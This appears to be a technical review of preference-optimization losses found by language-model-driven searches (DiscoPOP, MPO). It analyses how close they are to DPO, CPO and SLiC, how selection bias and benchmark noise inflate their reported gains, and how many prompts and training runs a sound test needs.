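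Neither Lu and colleagues nor Alfano and colleagues compared their discovered losses with online reinforcement learning such as RLHF, where the policy learns from new outputs during training. Alfano and colleagues consider RLHF the better approach when enough feedback is available. They cite several studies in which its usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), outperforms DPO, and they attribute this to learning from the policy's own outputs. However, DPO has occasionally outperformed PPO.

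Online methods are usually left out because they use information offline methods don't have. This is fair for a single training run on the ant, where the agent sees only the 1,280 recorded pairs. It is less convincing for the whole procedure, because the search that produced each loss had already run about 6.6 million trajectories in the simulator, with access to their true rewards. The target agent, which learned the three-legged task online from true rewards, scored 3,900, almost the same as the best discovered loss on clean data.

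A closer comparison would fit a reward model to the same 1,280 pairs and then train a policy against it in the simulator, without any new labels. This might work well despite random label errors. If the judge would otherwise always prefer the target agent, flipping 30% of labels shrinks the Bradley-Terry reward gap to log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but the target agent still has the higher reward. Reinforcement learning with a small drift penalty could then move the policy most of the way towards the target agent. But the policy might learn movements that the reward model wrongly scores highly, because the model's training pairs show only two ways of walking.

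For language models, iterative DPO is a useful intermediate baseline. It samples new answers from the current policy, has a judge compare them and trains on the new pairs. Replacing the DPO loss with a discovered loss in this procedure would show whether the discovered loss keeps its benefit when the data are no longer fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to this setting.

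Online methods also need their own tuning. Alfano and colleagues describe them as particularly sensitive to their settings, so a badly tuned PPO would be as poor a baseline as a badly tuned DPO. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs would no longer be fair, because an online run also has to generate and score new outputs. It would be better to give each method the same number of GPU-hours and report any additional judgements separately.

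## Checking whether a new formula is an old one with different constants

Some discovered losses are just DPO with a slightly different β, though a dozen lines of code can make this hard to see. A developer could get any gain from such a loss by tuning β in DPO. The names are little help, since "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss" doesn't suggest any connection to DPO. A short calculation usually shows how close a new loss is to DPO before anyone trains a model.

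### The procedure

Gradient descent uses only the slope of a loss, so two losses with the same slope at every ρ train the same policy, even if their formulas look different.

1. Write the loss as a function of ρ, and list anything else it depends on, such as the other pairs in the batch.
2. Plot its slope over the values of ρ that occur in training. Differentiate the whole expression, because a weight that varies with ρ adds a slope of its own.
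3. Divide out any constant that multiplies the whole loss.
4. Find the known loss, and the β, whose slope comes closest.
5. Train that known loss as a control, with the same data, SFT stage and learning rate.

Step 3 is possible because Adam-type optimisers divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Doubling the loss doubles both the gradient and the estimate, so the update hardly changes. The cancellation is imperfect if the training code clips large gradients first. The cancellation also doesn't apply to β, which changes how quickly the slope shrinks as ρ grows, or to the relative weight of an SFT term.

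For step 4, the ratio that Tang and colleagues use to measure the early penalty gives a first guess. Near ρ = 0, a smooth loss $f(\beta\rho)$ behaves like DPO with

$$\beta_{\text{DPO}}=2\beta\,\left|\frac{f''(0)}{f'(0)}\right|$$

The match can fail farther out, so the rest of the curve still needs checking.

Losses can also be compared algebraically. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, breaks each loss into three operations: adding a score to each answer, reweighting the difference between answers, and applying a curve to the result. An algorithm called Opal reduces the loss to a standard form or produces a counterexample showing that no such form exists. Of 33 methods, ten share one form, including DPO, and eight have no standard form. KTO is one of the eight because it gives different weights to different pairs for the same prompt.

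Opal is useful for spotting a renamed method, but its definition of equivalence is too loose for comparing training runs. Gaikwad counts two losses as the same if they imply the same preference orderings and best decisions. The DPO group therefore includes cDPO, even though cDPO assumes that some labels are wrong and stops widening the gap at a finite ρ, while DPO never stops. The classification is also inconsistent in places, since it requires a strictly monotone curve but accepts IPO, whose squared curve turns back up.

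### The losses found alongside DiscoPOP

The calculations in this part come from differentiating the code that Lu and colleagues print, using the search's settings of β = 0.05 and two pairs per device. The calculations themselves do not appear in the DiscoPOP paper.

| Loss | MT-Bench score | Closest known loss | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | DPO with β ≈ 0.056 | A short early phase that drives pairs apart |
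| AQL | 7.953 | SLiC with β = 0.05 | Keeps a small slope after the hinge stops |
| PADLL | 7.941 | DPO with β = 0.05 | Half the weight on pairs with ρ below zero |
| AQFL | 7.931 | Mixture of DPO and SLiC | The share of DPO varies from 50% towards 100% |
| CELL | 7.925 | Equal mixture of DPO and the exponential loss | None |
| PFL | 7.900 | DPO and SLiC with β = 1 | Much more weight on wrongly ranked pairs |

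DBAQL, the top scorer in the search, blends a logistic loss with an exponential one. The weight on the logistic loss is the sigmoid of the variance of ρ within the batch. It starts at 50% and reaches 99% when the two pairs on a device differ by 3 in ρ, which gives a variance of 4.5. The logistic loss divides βρ by 0.9, so at that point DBAQL is almost entirely DPO with β = 0.05/0.9 = 0.056. The code also computes the moving quantile that gives the loss its name, but never uses it.

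In the early phase, the total loss falls when the variance rises, because the logistic loss is lower than the exponential one near ρ = 0. GPT-4 probably didn't intend this. If the two pairs differ by 1, the effect pushes them apart about four times as strongly as the rest of the loss raises them, so the lower pair moves down. The effect is negligible once they differ by 4. After that, DBAQL has a β only 11% above DPO's. This probably doesn't explain its 0.09-point lead on MT-Bench, since halving DPO's β in the published run changed the score by only 0.02.

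AQL's adaptive part also does almost nothing. Its moving quantile can only range from 0.495 to 0.505, and the code multiplies it by β. The resulting loss curve is close to SLiC's, and the two losses scored within 1.3 points of each other on every AlpacaEval measure. But they were seven points apart against the SFT model on Reddit summaries, so either the small difference in shape matters there or the two training runs differed by chance.

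AQFL weights DPO and SLiC equally when ρ is near a quantile computed from the batch, and puts 88% of the weight on DPO when ρ is 20 away from that quantile. Two fixed mixtures in the printed run would serve as controls. The equal mixture scored 7.74, and the mixture of 80% DPO and 20% SLiC scored 7.86.

For CELL, the formula above gives a DPO β of 0.083. After removing overall scale, the slopes of the two losses agree within about 3% for ρ between −6 and 6, but at ρ = −20 CELL is over a third steeper. Tests of CELL should therefore include both DPO and the exponential loss as controls.

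PFL's code leaves out β, so it ran as if β were 1, 20 times the intended value. With DPO, that would hold the policy very close to the reference. PFL also pushes wrongly ranked pairs at least eight times as hard as correctly ranked ones at ρ = 0, so its poor AlpacaEval results could come from either change. In their appendix, Lu and colleagues account for the missing β by dividing βρ by 0.05. The formula in their main table omits this division, so anyone who copied it with β = 0.05 would train with a different loss from the one in the search.

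### Near-copies in the printed run

The same procedure applies to several candidates that GPT-4 treated as new ideas. GPT-4's first proposal was DPO with a margin of 0.1, but the margin is applied to ρ before β multiplies it, so it shifts βρ by only 0.005 and changes the slope by less than 0.5%. This loss scored 7.71, against 7.89 for DPO. GPT-4 later added a margin of 0.2 to PADLL, which changes almost nothing except the weight on pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2. The score fell from 7.94 to 7.61, and GPT-4 attributed the drop to the margin being too punitive. Both drops are much larger than PADLL's 0.05-point lead over DPO.

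Another candidate, which has the same dip as DiscoPOP, uses the same sigmoid of ρ but blends the logistic loss with SLiC's hinge instead of the exponential loss. The hinge and the exponential have the same value and slope at zero, so this loss also pushes pairs the wrong way at first, with the same slope of +0.039. The two differ mainly at larger ρ, where the hinge is steeper up to ρ = 20 and flat after that. This candidate scored 7.67, against 7.92 for DiscoPOP, so a dip is not enough for a high score.

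The slope at zero also reveals a programming error in GPT-4's label-smoothing candidate. The code sets one of the loss's two targets to zero, so the slope with respect to βρ becomes $\sigma(\beta\rho)-0.45$. This is positive at ρ = 0, and the only minimum is at ρ = −4, so training taught the model to favour rejected answers slightly. The candidate had the lowest score of the run, 6.43, and GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing might not suit preference training. Because of the error, the score is not evidence about label smoothing either way.

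### What the MPO search recovered

Alfano and colleagues did part of this reduction themselves. With $g$ fixed at the log-sigmoid, every loss they found in the one-step family was approximately

$$\alpha\log\pi(y_w)+\lambda\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w)-\beta\log\pi(y_l)\big)$$

This is CPO. After removing overall scale, two constants are left, β and the ratio α/λ, which the CPO baseline fixes at 1.

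Those constants can change the score by thousands of points. On the ant with 30% of labels flipped, the version found on mixed-quality data scored −3,967 ± 382, while the version found on data with 10% flips scored 3,279 ± 83. Even if the second figure is a copying error, hand-tuned CPO scored 2,000 ± 35, almost 6,000 points above the first. Comparing CPO with a loss that has a new shape therefore requires searching over both constants.

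The mixed-quality version also scored almost the same as SimPO, which has no SFT term, on mixed-quality data and at 30% flips. This is odd because the paper says this version has a high SFT weight. The paper's descriptions of the two versions may be swapped, which would also resolve the conflict between those weights and its claim that SFT protects against wrong labels.

The search in the two-step family recovered DPO, so replacing the KL divergence brought no gain. A separate baseline, f-DPO, supports this. It replaces the KL divergence with a member of another family, the f-divergences. Its Jensen-Shannon version scored within 1.2 combined standard errors of DPO on all four ant datasets for which Alfano and colleagues report it. They also saw no gain over the KL divergence in preliminary searches over f-divergences.

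Learning $g$ did help in this family, and the evidence for a new shape is fairly strong. On mixed-quality data, the score rose from 2,785 ± 78 with fixed $g$ to 3,202 ± 64 with learned $g$. At 30% flips, a kind of data that neither search had used, the same two losses scored 1,687 ± 58 and 2,253 ± 125, respectively. The fixed-$g$ search could already tune β by rescaling its input, and there was no SFT term to reweight, so a better β is unlikely to explain either gain.

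### Checking the signs of the simplified formulas

The simplified formulas for the MPO losses found on mixed-quality data and on 30% flips both contain 0.82 times what Alfano and colleagues call the SFT loss, which they define earlier as the negative log probability of the chosen trajectory. With that definition, the SFT term would work against the preference term, so here it must mean the log probability itself, and training must maximise the total.

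In the formula for 30% flips, the preference term is $\max(1.39\Delta^2,\;0.12\Delta)$, where Δ is again the policy's log probability of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The squared term has to count as zero when Δ is negative. The only square among the networks' building blocks for $g$ sets negative inputs to zero, and the simplified formula probably dropped this restriction.

The preference term for mixed-quality data, $1.7\Delta+0.33\Delta^2+0.36\Delta^3$, rises everywhere, so its direction is right whether or not its squared term has the same restriction. With the restriction, the slope at Δ = −2 is 6.0 instead of 4.7. The slope at Δ = 2 is 7.3 either way, so the restricted loss would weight correctly and wrongly ranked pairs almost equally.

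### Do the best losses favour correctly ranked pairs?

PADLL, DiscoPOP and the MPO loss found on 30% flips came from different searches, but all three give correctly ranked pairs relatively more weight than DPO does. One way to measure this is to divide the slope at a positive $\rho$ by the slope at $-\rho$. For DPO the ratio is $e^{-\beta\rho}$, which is always below 1.

| Loss | Ratio at ρ = ±5 | Ratio at ρ = ±15 |
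|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| DiscoPOP | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| AQFL | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| AQL | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| DBAQL | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| CELL | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| PFL | 0.002 | <0.001 |

These ratios are again calculated from the printed code. The AQFL figures assume a quantile of zero, the DBAQL figures leave out the early phase, and the PFL figures assume the policy's own probabilities rank the pair the same way as ρ does.

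The order of the losses by their ratios at ρ = ±5 is close to their order in the AlpacaEval results. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the orders were identical, is between 0.85 and 0.93 on the four AlpacaEval measures. This is the best sign of a common cause among the discovered losses, but it comes from one trained model per loss and from looking for a pattern after the results were known. The correlation is only 0.52 with each of the two raw win rates on Reddit summaries, and 0.22 with the MT-Bench scores. The AlpacaEval pattern is also weaker at ρ = ±15, where the correlations with the two win rates against GPT-4 are 0.52 and 0.72.

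Individual candidates in the printed run are mixed evidence for the pattern. The adaptive margin loss simplifies to DPO with twice the β on pairs where the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability, and no training on the others. It scored 7.52, which fits the pattern. GPT-4's focal loss also nearly ignores pairs once ρ is above about 5, but it scored 7.84, almost as high as DPO. *FocalPO* reverses that weighting by multiplying DPO's loss by a power of the probability that the policy assigns to the correct ranking, so wrongly ranked pairs count less.

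Such a weighting might help because a wrongly ranked pair may have a wrong label, or its two outputs may be almost equally good. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates the second case with two pairs under a logistic loss. In the first pair, the better solution leads by 10 points of reward, and the policy gives the correct ranking a probability of 50%. In the second, the lead is only 0.01 points, and the probability is 8%. The second pair's gradient is 1.85 times as large, although ranking that pair correctly hardly matters. PADLL's halving would make the two gradients about equal. However, it would also halve the gradient for wrongly ranked pairs with a large reward gap, which are the most important mistakes to correct.

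The theory of wrong labels supports a more moderate change. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) argues for losses in which $f(u)+f(-u)$ is a constant $C$. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)f(u)+\varepsilon f(-u)=(1-2\varepsilon)f(u)+\varepsilon C$$

Random flips then only shrink the loss by a constant factor, which Adam would largely cancel. Differentiating the condition gives $f'(u)=f'(-u)$, so the ratio in the table would be exactly 1 for every ρ. The theory explains why raising DPO's ratio towards 1 could help, but not why the ratio should go above 1 or why a loss should ignore wrongly ranked pairs completely. Symmetry also isn't enough in practice. LPO's preference term is symmetric apart from the extra weight on the chosen trajectory, and its agents still ended up worse than the original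 agent at 30% flips.

Lowering β is a simpler way to raise DPO's ratio. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped at random and each pair's ρ can move freely. Training then stops moving ρ where the ratio equals 0.3/0.7, which is at ρ = 17 for DPO with β = 0.05 and at ρ = 31 for PADLL. DPO would also stop at 31 with β = 0.0275. Part of PADLL's effect may therefore come from loosening the constraint on the policy, which a smaller β can do without a new formula.

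### Ablations that separate shape from scale

The main test for any of these losses is to sweep β for both the new loss and the most similar known loss. If DPO matches PADLL at some smaller β, the gain came from scale. If PADLL's best result is still better than DPO's best, the shape of the loss contributed to the gain, and a narrower comparison can show which part of the shape mattered.

| Question | Losses to compare |
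|---|---|
| Does it matter which pairs PADLL gives less weight? | PADLL, DPO with half weight on equally many random pairs, and DPO with half weight on correctly ranked pairs |
| Does DiscoPOP's dip help? | DiscoPOP, and the same loss with its blending weight held constant when computing gradients |
| Does DBAQL's early phase matter? | DBAQL, and DPO with β = 0.056 |
| Did PFL fail because of its scale? | PFL with β restored to 0.05, and DPO with β = 1 |
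| Why does the MPO loss found on 30% flips work? | SFT plus a multiple of max(0, Δ), SFT plus a multiple of its square, and CPO with both constants tuned |

Treating DiscoPOP's blending weight as a constant when computing the gradient would change the slope at zero from +0.039 to −0.0375, which removes the push in the wrong direction, and would leave the tails unchanged. In the last row, the first two losses both ignore wrongly ranked pairs, but only the squared one pushes harder as a correctly ranked pair improves. If the two scored the same, ignoring wrongly ranked pairs would explain the result, and the growing slope would be unnecessary.

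A search could also screen out near-copies before training models with them. Gu and colleagues already reject pair weightings whose standard deviation is too small a fraction of the mean. The DiscoPOP run's decaying-weights candidate gives the two pairs on each device weights of 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of about 5% of the mean, so a threshold of 10% would have rejected it as a copy of DPO. A similar test on the loss's slope, after removing overall scale and choosing the best-fitting β, would also have caught the candidate with a margin of 0.1 and the one with half of DPO's β.

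## Separating a real gain from luck in selection

Two nearly identical losses should get almost the same score, apart from noise. But in the printed DiscoPOP run, DPO with a tiny margin added scored 0.18 points below DPO on MT-Bench, twice the 0.09 points by which the best candidate in the search beat DPO. If noise can move a score that far, some of the roughly 100 candidates will beat DPO by luck, and the search keeps whichever scores highest.

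### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a search tests $n$ equally good losses with a true score of μ, and every measured score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $s$. The highest score is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n]=\mu+\kappa_n s$$

where κ is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 100 therefore scores about 2.5 standard deviations too high, although it is no better than the rest. If researchers trained and scored that loss again, its new score would on average fall back to μ. Testing 50 candidates instead of 100 reduces the bias by only a tenth, while halving the noise cuts it in half.

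Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate that part with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. In simplified form,

$$\text{expected true lead}=h^2\times\text{measured lead},\qquad h^2=\frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

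Both leads are measured from the average candidate, and $v$ is the variance in true quality among the candidates. If $v$ is zero, the whole lead is luck. If $v$ is four times $s^2$, then $h^2$ is 0.8, and a winner that scored 10 points above the average is probably about 8 points above it in true quality.

Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics. These loops didn't train any models. A search for loss functions does, which adds another source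 of noise.

### Noise in the DiscoPOP scores

DPO scored 7.888 on MT-Bench and the best candidate, DBAQL, scored 7.978, a lead of 14.5 points in total over 160 answers. If all 100 or so candidates were exactly as good as DPO, noise with a standard deviation of 0.09/2.51 = 0.036 would be enough to produce this lead, because the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

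Lu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs with the same loss, so we have to estimate the noise from runs that were almost repeats. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so dividing each difference by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a rough estimate of $s$.

| Runs compared | Scores | Difference | Estimate of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and the released DPO model | 7.888, 7.810 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
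| DPO and DPO with a margin of 0.1 | 7.888, 7.709 | 0.178 | 0.126 |
| DPO and DPO with batch weights of 0.9 and 1 | 7.888, 7.872 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| PADLL and PADLL with a margin of 0.2 | 7.941, 7.613 | 0.328 | 0.232 |

Each comparison has a weakness. Hugging Face trained the released DPO model, perhaps with different software, and the model's score of 7.810 may come from a different evaluation. Unlike the other scores, it is probably rounded to two decimals, because an average of 160 whole or half marks can be 7.8094 or 7.8125 but not 7.810.

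The margin of 0.1 changes DPO's initial slope by only about 0.25%, so that run is the closest to a true repeat. The batch weights change the emphasis on individual pairs by about 10%, so more of the difference between those two scores might be real. The last estimate is probably too high because PADLL had the best score in its run and so was likely lucky. Even so, the version with a margin scored 0.28 below DPO, which is hard to explain by such a small change to the formula.

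Treating DPO and its three near-copies as four measurements of the same loss gives an average of 7.820 and a standard deviation of 0.081. With only four scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the noise is wide, from 0.046 to 0.30, but even its lower end is above 0.036. The interval assumes that the four losses are equally good and that the noise is normally distributed.

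DBAQL's lead could still be partly real. Most candidates were worse than DPO, so fewer than 100 had a realistic chance of the top score. The near-copies also suggest that DPO's score of 7.888 was lucky, in which case DBAQL's lead over DPO's true score is larger than 0.09. The next table shows how much noise would produce the lead by luck under different assumptions.

| Candidates as good as DPO | κ | Noise needed if DPO's true score is 7.888 | Noise needed if it is 7.820 |
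|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.059 | 0.103 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.049 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.036 | 0.063 |

The estimated noise of 0.081 is enough in six of the eight cases. It falls slightly short in the other two, which assume both that DPO was lucky and that only 10 or 20 candidates were as good.

The breeders' equation gives a similar answer for PADLL. Excluding the label-smoothing loss with the programming error, the trained candidates in the printed run averaged 7.70, with a standard deviation of 0.178. If the noise is 0.081, then $h^2$ is 0.79, and PADLL's lead of 0.24 over the average candidate shrinks to 0.19. This puts its estimated true score at 7.89, which equals DPO's measured score but is 0.07 above the average of DPO and its near-copies. Hu and Tang also found that the equation shrinks scores too little when a few candidates are extremely bad,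 as a few were here. A small real gain is possible, but the scores are too noisy to establish one.

All of these runs used the same 80 questions, so the estimates don't account for luck in the choice of questions. A loss that does well on these questions may have no advantage on others. Missing marks add a little more noise. One score in the log is 7.60062893081761, which is a total of 1,208.5 divided by 159 marks, so one of the 160 marks must be missing. If the missing mark was a 1, leaving it out raised the average by 0.04, almost half of DBAQL's lead.

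### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval disagree

A better loss should also tend to do well on a second benchmark. The next table ranks the seven published losses on MT-Bench and on two of the AlpacaEval measures.

| Loss | MT-Bench score | MT-Bench rank | AlpacaEval rank, raw, against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval rank, length-controlled, against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
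| PADLL | 7.941 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The rank correlation between MT-Bench and the raw win rate against GPT-4 is 0.32, but it falls to −0.09 when PFL, which ranks last on both, is excluded. MT-Bench's rank correlation with the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model is −0.25.

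Seven losses are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The coefficient would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The search had also already removed the weaker candidates, so the seven had similar MT-Bench scores. A correlation is usually lower over a narrow range, so MT-Bench could still separate good losses from terrible ones.

Including the hand-designed losses and the released DPO model widens the range of MT-Bench scores, but their correlation with the raw AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 is only 0.05. The pairwise version of KTO has by far the lowest MT-Bench score of the 11 models, 7.603, yet ranks fourth on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks contain different kinds of questions, so some of the disagreement may be real. But a search that ranks candidates by MT-Bench differences of a few hundredths of a point has little chance of finding the loss that does best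 on AlpacaEval.

### Gains that are larger than the noise

Luck in selection is a much weaker explanation for the best result on the Three-Legged Ant. With 30% of labels flipped, the best discovered loss led the best hand-designed loss by 1,368 points, or about 15 combined standard errors. Alfano and colleagues report scores for nine discovered losses. If all nine losses were equally good and each score had a standard error of 82 points, luck would raise the highest score above its true value by about 1.5 standard errors, or 120 points. The search also averaged the results of many agents in each update instead of keeping a single lucky result.

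On clean data, by contrast, its lead over LPO was only 1.3 combined standard errors, and choosing the best of nine could easily account for that.

Repeated training can rule out only this kind of luck, not the possibility that a loss fits the ant too closely.

### EvoRank and the headroom for better losses

In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) measured what happens when the possible gains are smaller than the noise. They used a language model to improve a system that ranks hotels in search results, with data from 399,000 searches on the travel site Expedia. Their main measure was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant hotels appear near the top of the list.

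In their first experiment, the language model could change only the training objective of LambdaMART, a standard ranking method built from decision trees. More exactly, it rewrote the code for the gradient. Each candidate trained on a small set of searches, which took between 5 and 40 seconds. Scores on the selection data rose steadily, but results on about 60,000 new searches showed almost no progress:

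- The final selections gained between 0.0004 and 0.0014 over the default objective.
- The best evolved objective beat its own starting version by 0.0002, with a p-value of 0.76.
- A random search with the same budget did at least as well.
- Every evolved objective did worse than LambdaMART with its ordinary settings tuned.

Removing parts of the discovered objectives changed NDCG@10 by 0.0005 to 0.008, mostly by less than 0.005. The 95% margin of error on the selection data was 0.007 to 0.009, so most of the changes the search was meant to make were too small to detect reliably with this score.

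Patel and Patel then increased the number of searches used to score each candidate from 1,600 to 6,000. The noise fell by half, as expected with a sample almost four times as large, and the gain on new data tripled. Giving the language model expert knowledge made the search faster but didn't improve results on new data. More detailed feedback made no measurable difference. The best objective contained a harmful part, a blending weight that changed from one search to another. Patel and Patel found it by removing components one at a time, which took five evaluations. Replacing the weight with a constant improved all three of their measures.

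In the second experiment, the language model could change the whole ranking system, including the input features and the combination of models. Before running the search, Patel and Patel checked whether the system had enough room for improvement compared with the noise. They built one candidate by hand from earlier work and required its gain to be at least 2.5 times the noise. It gained 0.013 and passed. All three searches then beat the tuned baseline on new data, the best by 0.0057 (95% confidence interval 0.0041 to 0.0073). The gains on new data were about 70% as large as those on the selection data.

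They conclude that the choice of what to search matters more than the search algorithm. A version of *EvoX*, which rewrites its own search strategy, had twice the budget but did no better than the original three runs.

The evidence comes from one dataset and from decision trees, so it doesn't establish how much room there is for better preference losses. But DiscoPOP's search began with no sign that another loss could beat DPO by a wide margin. SLiC, IPO and KTO had already scored below DPO on MT-Bench, so none of the hand-designed losses in the opening prompt would have passed the headroom check. An unfamiliar loss could still have beaten DPO by a wide margin. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, pairwise losses such as DPO and IPO also performed similarly once tuned.

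The Ant task with 30% of labels flipped would probably have passed the check. A hand-designed loss with zero gradient on wrongly ranked pairs would have been a suitable loss to test there. In preference learning, the room for improvement may therefore depend more on label quality than on the exact shape of the loss.

### Separate tasks for search, choice and final test

A sound test of a discovered loss uses three sets of tasks, and no result from a later set may influence an earlier decision.

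| Stage | Losses tested | Training runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | About 100 | One each | Find promising candidates |
| Choice | The best 10 to 20 | Several new runs each | Choose one loss |
| Final test | The chosen loss and tuned baselines | Many new runs each | Measure the gain |

The final test needs its own set because choosing among losses also biases the winner's score. The highest-scoring of seven equally good losses scores about 1.35 standard errors too high, or 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The final test avoids this bias if only one discovered loss reaches it. The three sets should also differ in more than their prompts. Using new preference data and a different judge in the final test would reveal a loss that had only adapted to the training data or to one judge's preferences.

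Retraining only the best candidates reduces the compute needed for selection. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) recommends this for noisy program searches and estimates that evaluating only the top 20% more thoroughly takes half the resources of evaluating every candidate that way. In the DiscoPOP search, averaging four new runs for each of the top 20 losses would have taken 320 GPU-hours and reduced the noise from 0.081 to about 0.04. Researchers should leave the original search score out of the new average, because the loss may have reached the top 20 by luck.

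Holding back data hurts selection when data are scarce. Hu and Tang tried choosing a candidate on half of a small question set and confirming it on the other half. With 16 questions in total, candidates chosen this way scored 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower than those chosen by taking the best scorer on all 16. The final test should therefore use new questions rather than ones taken from an already small selection set, and it needs many of them. In their experiments, 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

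### How many prompts a two-point gain needs

DiscoPOP's raw win rate on AlpacaEval was about two points higher than DPO's, with standard errors of 1.02 and 0.97. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models answer different prompts, the number needed, as a multiple of AlpacaEval's size, is

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1.02^2+0.97^2)}{2^2}\approx 3.9$$

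The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The test would need about 3,200 prompts, but AlpacaEval has a little over 800.

Testing both models on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, because the effect of prompt difficulty that the models share cancels out. If the two models' results have a correlation of $r$, the number needed is multiplied by $1-r$.

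| Correlation between the models' results | Multiple of AlpacaEval | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3,200 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1,600 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 800 |

AlpacaEval is therefore large enough only if the correlation is about 0.75 or higher. Researchers can calculate the correlation from individual verdicts, which take little space to publish. They can also use a paired bootstrap, as Patel and Patel did with searches. They draw a new sample of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference between the models. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference depends on the particular prompts.

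### How many training runs

Evaluating on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $t$ points and each loss has $m$ runs, this variation adds $2t^2/m$ to the squared standard error of the difference between two losses' mean win rates.

To detect a two-point gain as before, the total standard error must be about 0.71 points, or 0.51 when squared. With 3,200 shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the prompts use up half of that. The rest allows for about $8t^2$ runs per loss:

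| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per loss | GPU-hours to train both losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 | 16 |
| 1 point | 8 | 64 |
| 2 points | 32 | 256 |

The GPU-hour figures assume four GPU-hours per run, as in the DiscoPOP search. Two runs would be too few in practice, because researchers also have to estimate the noise. If DPO's scores varied as much on AlpacaEval as they did in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which used a different model and tasks, the test would need about 40 runs per loss.

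Training runs for both losses should use the same random seeds, since some of the variation from data order may then cancel. A bootstrap that resamples both training runs and prompts can account for the uncertainty from each.

Methods with similar averages can also differ greatly in reliability. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a method that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has a slightly higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine times out of ten. They recommend reporting the probability of improvement, a measure from reinforcement learning research that gives the chance that one run of a method beats one run of another. This measure suits a developer who can train only one model, but someone who can train ten and keep the best may prefer the erratic method. On the ant, where some losses usually worked but occasionally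 failed badly, both the average and this probability would be useful.

### Control searches

To measure how much luck alone can contribute, researchers could train DPO ten times with different seeds, score each model on the selection benchmark and calculate the standard deviation. The best of 100 equally good losses would be expected to lead by about 2.5 times that figure. With the DiscoPOP recipe, the ten runs would take about 40 GPU-hours, a tenth of the search's compute, and would estimate the noise to within roughly a quarter. This would have removed most of the uncertainty about the scores in the run log.

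A different control tests whether the language model uses the scores to write better losses. It repeats the search with the same prompts and number of candidates, but gives the model random scores from a realistic range. Since these scores don't depend on training, the model can write all the losses before anyone trains a policy. Researchers then train and score those losses normally, choose the best in the same way as in the real search, and compare the two winners on the final test. If they do equally well, the search benefited from trying many losses rather than from feedback.

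Random scores make a better control than no scores because they keep the conversation the same, and the language model is still shown apparent successes it can build on. When Lu and colleagues removed the scores in their image-classification experiment, the proposals got worse, but scores on that task may be much less noisy than MT-Bench scores.

Results from other program searches show why each search needs its own control. Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that coordinate several calls to a model to solve competition mathematics problems. They compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with repeatedly asking a language model for new programs and keeping the best. Repeated sampling seemed better after three evaluations of each selected program, but after ten, ShinkaEvolve's program had a 49% chance of beating the one from repeated sampling. Both methods had chosen their programs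 from noisy scores, and these programs did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote among the model's answers.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how far this result extends. It argues that the simple methods don't consistently beat both ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, in any area that Gideoni and colleagues tested. It also reports that the simple methods do worse in three areas that it adds. Feedback may therefore help in some searches but not others.

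One real search and one control are not enough to separate a real gain from luck, because either could have a lucky run. Three of each would take about 2,400 GPU-hours with the DiscoPOP setup. Training on the simulated ant takes far less compute, so researchers could repeat a small search driven by a language model many times there and score the winning loss functions by their true reward.
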